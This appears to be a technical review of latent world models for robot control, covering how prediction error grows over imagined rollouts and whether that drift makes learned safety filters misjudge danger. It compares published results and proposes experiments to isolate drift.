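Few papers report the error at each horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) reports it for three models on the same four simulated control tasks, with three training runs each. One is its own model, whose latent dynamics borrow some structure from the physics of energy. The others are DreamerV3, an agent built on a recurrent state-space model, and TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead in a latent space. The table averages their errors over the four tasks and also lists the other 2026 measurements.

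| System | Steps | Measure | Error at those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, in *HaM-World* | 3, 7 | squared latent distance | 9.6, 16.2 |
| TD-MPC2, in *HaM-World* | 3, 7, 20 | squared latent distance | 3.9, 4.1, 4.5 |
| The paper's own model, in *HaM-World* | 3, 7, 20 | squared latent distance | 1.0, 2.7, 10.6 |
| DINO-WM on Wall, in Alrasheed and colleagues | 1, 5, 9 | latent error per image patch | 1.77, 2.37, 2.83 |
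| Recurrent state-space models, in Berger and colleagues | up to 50 | distance between body positions | grows; curves only |
| 350-million-parameter video model, in Hansen and Wang | 24 frames | image error against a repeated frame | one score per sequence |

No row in the table looks like rapid exponential growth. In *HaM-World*, the squared error of the paper's own model grew about elevenfold from step 3 to step 20, so the unsquared error grew about 3.3-fold. If earlier errors neither grew nor shrank on their own, independent new errors at each step would have produced a 2.6-fold increase, and identical ones a 6.7-fold increase. The model's errors therefore seem to partly cancel. However, a growth rate of a few per cent per step would be hard to detect over only 20 steps.

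The error in the DINO-WM row grows even more slowly. It rose by only 60% by step 9, whereas independent errors would have tripled it. Much of the first-step error may be a constant offset, such as slight blurring, that does not build up.

Averaging error over the whole latent can also hide important drift in a small part of it. On PointMaze, the total error had more than doubled by step 17. In single-step predictions on both tasks, the 20% of image patches that the detector ranked most suspicious held about a third of the error, and deep into a rollout they held over 80%. Together, these figures imply that the error in those patches grew about fivefold while the error elsewhere shrank. By then the imagined agent was in a part of the maze that the real one never visited.

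### Why latent distances do not compare

The errors in the table can't be used to rank the models, because each model's error is measured in its own learned latent space. Doubling every latent in a model and adjusting the rest of the network to match would quadruple the squared error without changing the predictions. The latent spaces also differ in size, with 48 dimensions for the paper's own model and 128 for TD-MPC2.

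Comparing error growth instead of absolute error does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how growth is measured. Between steps 3 and 7, DreamerV3 added the most error (6.6, compared with 1.7 for the paper's own model), but its error grew by a smaller factor (1.7, compared with 2.7).

The braking cart shows how arbitrary such a growth factor can be. If its latent consists of position in metres and speed in metres per second, the drift after 38 steps of braking is 52 times the drift after one step. If position is in centimetres instead, the factor is about 1,300, even though the imagined cart moves identically. Most of the first step's error is in the speed, and changing the unit of position changes how much that error counts relative to error in position.

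A flat row is just as ambiguous. TD-MPC2 normalises its latents, which limits how far apart any two can be. The published numbers don't show whether its error of about 4 is a modest offset in a model that tracks the robot well or is already close to the distance between unrelated states.

*SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a world model for quadrotors, measures drift with a unitless *compounding ratio*, the error of a free-running rollout divided by the error of teacher-forced predictions at the same horizon. A ratio near 1 means feeding the model its own outputs adds little error. Over long horizons, the latent model's ratio stayed closer to 1 than the baseline's did. However, a model with poor one-step predictions can also have a ratio near 1, and the ratio still depends on how the latent space weights its different components.

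Measuring error in physical units, such as metres of body position, avoids most of these problems because the units mean the same thing for every model, as long as the decoder is good enough. Researchers can also compare the models' decisions directly. In *HaM-World*, two models scored the same 64 candidate action sequences from each of 600 starting situations. The paper's own model picked the truly best sequence 33% of the time, and TD-MPC2 picked it 15% of the time.

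### How long a rollout stays useful

Experiments that vary the rollout length have had conflicting results. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) trained a simulated car on a mixture of real and imagined driving. The return was highest, at 371, with a horizon of 5 steps. At 20 steps it fell to 286, although the critic's estimates of future reward were at their highest. This looks like the same optimism that Berger and colleagues observed. But the longer horizon also raised the ratio of imagined to real steps in training from 5 to 20, so drift may not be the only cause.

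*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found the opposite for robot policies that output long chunks of actions. Of imagined rollouts lasting 10, 25 and 50 environment steps, the longest gave the best policy. The method uses subchunks of five actions, so if the model makes one prediction per subchunk, 50 environment steps require only ten predictions. In *Dreamer-SAC*, one step spans 20 simulation frames. A cap of "25 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much time a step covers and how often the model reuses its own output.

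Drift also depends on the task. *HaM-World* kept its trained models fixed and lengthened only the planner's look-ahead, from 6 steps to 20. The return rose by 5% on the cart-pole task but fell by 9% on the running cheetah, 16% on an arm reaching for a target and 86% on a finger spinning an object. Latent error had also grown fastest on the finger task, about 16-fold between steps 3 and 20. These results agree with Lambert and colleagues that a horizon that is safe for one system can be far too long for another, even with the same kind of model.

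### A measurement that would settle the question

The missing experiment would use the world model of an existing latent safety filter on a task that has a simulator, such as the toppling blocks. The safety policy would act in imagination for 50 steps, starting from ordinary states and from states close to failure, and the simulator would replay its actions. At every step, the researchers would record the world model's error in a physical quantity that defines failure, such as the tilt of a block.

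Two reference values would make the rollout error interpretable. One is the error when the model receives an observation at every step, which shows how much comes from the encoder and decoder. The other is the difference between two unrelated states from the same task. Once the rollout error reaches that level, the predicted state is no closer to the true state than an unrelated one would be. The results should include the worst 5% of rollouts as well as the average, since a few bad rollouts may be enough to make the learned values rate unsafe states as safe.

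The same rollouts could be used to test every warning signal: ensemble disagreement at each step, its running total, the decode-and-encode change and the spread among samples. The comparison would have to be between rollouts of the same task at the same step. Otherwise, a signal could score well just because it and the drift both tend to be higher on hard tasks or late in a rollout.

If drift stayed close to the lower reference value for 25 steps, current rollout caps would be adequate for that task, and a longer cap might be too. If drift rose sooner but a signal rose with it, the program could stop each rollout at the right moment or lower the learned safety value by the right amount. If drift rose and every signal stayed flat, only a fixed cap or a better model would help. Repeating the test with a model trained on many-step predictions would show how much this training reduces drift.

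## Whether drift makes the learned safety value wrong

A safety filter acts only on whether the learned value clears a threshold, so measuring drift, even carefully, does not show how many of the filter's decisions are wrong. Large drift may change no decisions if it never moves a value across the threshold, while a small error that does may let the robot crash. Evidence on whether drift makes the safety value wrong is mixed, and most of it does not separate drift from other faults.

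### Where an error changes the decision

An error changes the sign of a safety value only if the error is larger than the true value's distance from zero. For the braking cart at 10 m/s, the learned value is 48 cm too high at every distance, but it has the wrong sign only between 9.52 m and 10 m from the wall. If a test drew distances uniformly between 0 and 48 m, the learned value would have the correct sign 99% of the time.

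A filter using that value would still fail on almost every approach. It lets the task policy drive on until one more step would bring the learned value to zero. The cart covers half a metre per step, so the filter intervenes between 9.52 m and 10.02 m from the wall, but the real cart needs 10 m to stop. Any filter that intervenes as late as possible will bring the robot to the learned boundary. Tests on states spread evenly over a room therefore understate how much an error at the boundary matters.

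A threshold of 0.5 m would prevent these crashes at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, where the error is 1.9 m, it would not.

### A simulated car whose value survives

The best evidence that a latent safety value can be accurate comes from Nakamura and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car. The car's state is only a position and a heading, so they could compute the exact safety value on a grid. They compared their latent filter with one trained by the same reinforcement learning program on the true states, the true dynamics and the exact margin.

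| | Learned from true states | Learned in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states judged safe, share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe states judged unsafe, share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Safe starts that the safety policy kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

About 22% of all states were unsafe, so the latent filter missed roughly 1.4% of the unsafe states and the other filter 5%. Together, the encoder, the classifier, the learned dynamics and the 25-step rollouts barely reduced accuracy. Their errors may have partly cancelled, since a slightly cautious classifier could offset some of the optimism caused by drift. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with a large harmful effect from drift.

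The F1 score makes both filters look better than they are. Given the car's turning circle and the obstacle's size, about 71% of the unsafe states lie inside the obstacle, where the car has already crashed. A perfect collision detector that never looked ahead would score about 0.96. The safety value is needed only for the other 29%, where a crash is unavoidable but has not happened yet. If all the states the latent filter wrongly labeled safe were in this group, it missed about 5% of the group, which is still a good result.

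The car was an easy case. The world model learned from 2,000 trajectories of random driving in a square 2 m wide, with only three steering commands. The recordings continued after a collision, so they also showed the car inside the obstacle. The simulator supplied the failure labels, and a car that could no longer avoid a crash hit the obstacle within about 15 steps, well inside the 25-step cap. The bag of Skittles was a far more complicated system, and the team had only 1,300 trajectories of it. The good results on the car show that a safety value learned from imagined rollouts can be accurate, but not how often it would be on harder tasks.

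### Large latent error with small value error

A second result suggests that drift need not make the value wrong. It comes from VPFlow, the October 2026 goal-reaching agent trained to predict values instead of latents. Hu and Xu compared it with a version trained to match latents, using successful episodes of a simulated manipulation task. They ran each agent's executed actions through its world model for 16 steps and compared the imagined latents with those encoded from the camera images. The value-trained agent had larger latent errors throughout, but the difference in value between its imagined and encoded latents was typically smaller.

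So latent distance can be a poor guide to value error. However, this result concerns reaching goals, and there are reasons to doubt that it carries over to safety:

- VPFlow's value is a discounted count of the steps to the goal, so a small error in progress changes it only slightly. A safety value may drop from nearly +1 to nearly −1 when a block begins to tip.
- The same critic scored both latents. A small gap shows that the critic treats them alike, and it could be wrong about both.
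- Episodes in which a wrong value led the agent astray would tend to end in failure, and the comparison left failures out.

Most latent safety filters also train their dynamics models to match latents, so nothing in that training pushes prediction errors toward directions that have little effect on the safety value.

### When recordings contain few failures

Seo and colleagues used much the same car, with the same obstacle and the same kind of exact grid solution, but had little data on danger. Of their 1,050 trajectories, only the 50 random ones could enter doomed states. The plain latent filter, which treats the model's predictions as correct, classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe. That is no better than a perfect collision detector with no look-ahead, which would have missed about 29%.

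Its safety policy kept the car safe on 98% of roughly 10,000 safe starts, but on only 63% of 181 safe starts with the car pointed towards the obstacle.

Imagined jumps out of danger, like the "teleporting" car's, could explain these errors. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty-aware filter, which counts overly uncertain transitions as failures, classified only 5% of unsafe states as safe and raised the success rate on the 181 hard starts to 82%. The plain filter therefore probably misclassified many unsafe states as safe because it relied on unfamiliar predictions.

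They then varied the number of random trajectories. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, so a filter that labels every state safe scores 0.5.

| Random trajectories | Accuracy of the failure classifier | Balanced accuracy, plain filter | Balanced accuracy, uncertain transitions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
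| 10 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first row can be explained without drift. The classifier was trained without any examples of failure, and the obstacle covers about a fifth of the square, so labeling every state safe would give roughly the 0.82 accuracy reported. A value built on such a classifier would be positive everywhere, even with perfect dynamics. In the later rows, the plain filter and the classifier improve together, and both dip at 100 random trajectories. More data on danger improves both the classifier and the dynamics, so these results can't show how much of the error came from each.

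With 500 random trajectories, the plain filter performed as well as the uncertainty-aware one. At least for this car, enough recordings of dangerous situations removed the problem, with no need to change the rollouts.

### Failures that remain on robot arms

Latent filters usually reduce failures on robot arms, but often by less than hoped. In the toppling-blocks simulation, Nakamura and colleagues' filter lowered the failure rate from 36% to 20% over 50 runs. With the real bag of Skittles, a policy that grips the closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled.

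In the block-plucking task, Seo and colleagues' plain filter reduced failures from 41% to 30%, while the uncertainty-aware version reduced them to 20%. With a second task policy, which had learned by imitating safe demonstrations, the plain filter increased failures from 44% to 51%. When the team also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, it increased them from 58% to 62%. In one of these harder runs, the plain filter detected the danger too late and then proposed abrupt movements that toppled the blocks. We would expect this from a safety policy that has learned to choose actions whose imagined outcomes are better than their real ones.

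The plain filter did worst on a real game of Jenga. The team replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. With the plain filter, the tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays, even though the team had raised that filter's threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 to allow for its inflated values. With the uncertainty-aware filter, it collapsed in 8%.

Nobody can compute exact safety values for these tasks, so when the tower falls, the critic could have overrated the situation, or the safety policy could have chosen badly from a state that was still safe. The failure rates show that something in the filter is wrong often enough to matter, and the gap between the two Jenga filters suggests that unfamiliar predictions are a cause. Neither result shows that error built up over many imagined steps.

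### Errors towards caution

Model error can also make a safety value too low, as it did when Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data in which their car never turned right. A geometric calculation gives an idea of how large this error could be. Suppose the car is driving straight and the centre of the obstacle is 45 cm to the left of its path. If the car can turn right, it can wait until the centre is 36 cm ahead before turning. If it can't, it has to turn left across the front of the obstacle, starting when the centre is still 1.25 m ahead. Over all positions, removing right turns adds about 70% to the set of states that are outside the obstacle but from which a collision is unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues show the learned unsafe set only as a picture, so it is unclear how closely it matches this calculation.

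Missing data can make the learned safety value too cautious if the recordings lack an escape manoeuvre, or too optimistic if they never show the robot entering danger.

An overly cautious filter can cause failures if it assigns too low a value to the action that would have prevented them. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safe response was to lift the pan before the wax overheated. A filter that learned from ordinary camera images lifted it in only 3 of 20 trials. Its value often fell below the threshold early enough, and the safety policy took over. But the world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, and the policy had learned not to lift it.

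### Faults that look like drift

The camera cannot measure temperature, so the latent in the wax experiment also omits information needed to judge safety. By one estimate, ordinary images removed at least 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheated, compared with 85% for ordinary and infrared images together. In a simulated version, Kim and colleagues let a vehicle drive over a hot plate and made the burn visible only after the vehicle had left. The safety policy learned to stay on the plate, where no failure would appear in its images. Predicting those images more accurately would only have reinforced this behavior.

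An encoder can also drop information that the images do contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, from November 2026, tests this with a ball in a maze that contains a movable block. The two scenes in each of 600 pairs differed only in the block's position, which made the same proposed push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The world model's latents for the two scenes were nearly identical, and a filter using them gave both scenes the same answer in all 600 pairs. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs.

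These errors cannot come from drift, because the filter evaluates each push from a freshly encoded latent, without any imagined rollout. The study calibrated both filters to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions. The filter on the world model's latent then refused 30% of the safe actions, compared with 16% for the filter on the separate encoder. The world-model filter also accepted 15% of the actions made dangerous by the block, despite its overall rate of about 2%.

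The study also gives a way to detect this problem before anyone trains a value. It groups similar latents and actions into cells and measures the *overlap*, which is the share of safe actions that fall in the same cell as a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse every recorded dangerous one. The overlap was 96–97% for the world model's latent and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on the number of cells, and a trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting refusals. The study covers only one maze and one world model.

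Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement that spills Skittles and let their filter intervene. It prevented the spill with two bags in unfamiliar colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but the dynamics model still predicted the behaviour of the old ones, which would be a bias in single predictions rather than drift.

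Reinforcement learning also adds errors. Nakamura and colleagues' filter that used true states and Hsu and colleagues' networks both made optimistic errors without a world model. Attributing every false safe in a latent filter to its world model would therefore overstate the effect of drift.

### Sixteen steps without an observation

Kim and colleagues' measurements come closest to isolating drift. They gave each world model five steps of recorded observations and tested whether its classifier detected failures from the encoded latent. Then they had the model predict 16 more steps from the recorded actions alone and tested the same classifier on the imagined latents. The table converts their results into the share of actual failure states that the classifier labelled safe.

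| World model | Encoded latents | Imagined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, camera only | 5% | 4% |
| Simulated vehicle, camera and infrared | 1% | 4% |
| Real wax, camera only | 0% | 19% |
| Real wax, camera and infrared | 1% | 20% |

For the real wax, both models recognized failures almost perfectly from encoded latents but missed about one in five from imagined latents. The F1 score barely changed because most of the states were safe. For the model with both cameras, it fell only from 0.999 to 0.986.

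Drift is the most natural explanation, since the encoder, dynamics and classifier stayed the same and only the observations stopped. The wax fails when its brightness in the infrared image passes a fixed limit, so an imagined temperature that lags slightly behind the real one would be enough to hide a failure. But the classifier was trained on encoded latents, so it may also misclassify an imagined latent that has the right temperature. The hardware results come from only 40 held-out trajectories.

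The table also measures the margin function, not the safety value. A failure that the classifier misses at one step can still lower the value if the classifier detects it a few steps later. Overheated wax tends to stay hot, so the classifier has several chances to detect it, but a block that falls off the table and out of view may be detectable at only one step. The number of missed margins that would end up as false safes is therefore unknown.

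In the simulated vehicle with only an ordinary camera, 16 imagined steps made almost no difference to the classifier's errors. The classifier already missed 5% of failures when it had observations, so the main problem was information missing from the images.

### An experiment that would isolate drift

No published study seems to have varied the rollout cap, the number of steps $K$ in the training loss and the discount factor $\gamma$ while holding the encoder and classifier fixed. The simulated car would suit such a study well because its exact values are known.

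The standard car's one drawback is that a doomed car crashes before a 20- or 25-step cap takes effect. Limiting its turning rate to 0.2 radians per second would fix that. The car would then have to start turning at least 2.3 m from the obstacle's centre, and if it turned a moment too late, it would drive for another 43 steps before clipping the edge. The room would have to be larger, but the state would still have only three variables, so a grid could give the exact answer.

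The encoder should be frozen and use only the observation, as in DINO-WM, so that changes to the dynamics can't change the encoded latents. Researchers could then train filters in stages, adding one possible source of error at each stage.

| The critic learns from | Error added at this stage |
|---|---|
| True states and exact margins | reinforcement learning |
| Latents encoded from the simulator's images, exact margins | information missing from the latent |
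| The same latents, learned margins | the failure classifier |
| Predicted latents, restarted from real data after every step | bias in single predictions |
| Predicted latents, longer rollouts | drift |

In the last two stages, the researchers could try caps of 1, 5, 25, 50 and 100 steps, $K$ of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and $\gamma$ of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. Training each of these 60 combinations five times would produce 300 filters, which is feasible for networks this small. Every filter should learn from the same number of stored transitions and updates, because otherwise a longer cap would also mean more training data. At each $\gamma$, the researchers should compare the learned value with the exact discounted and undiscounted values. Otherwise, they would blame the world model for false safes that the discount alone causes.

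The main result would be the share of doomed states outside the obstacle that are judged safe, grouped by the number of steps to the crash. The researchers should also let a task policy drive at the obstacle under each filter and count the crashes, since that is when an error at the boundary matters.

If false safes became more common as the cap rose from 1 to 100, drift would be damaging the learned value. If they were equally common at every cap but became rarer as $K$ increased, the main cause would be bias passed along the chain of backups. If they were already common in the second or third stage, something other than the rollouts or the dynamics would need fixing first. The experiment should be run twice, once with thorough recordings and once with scarce data on danger, because the car whose value held up and the car whose value failed differed in this respect.
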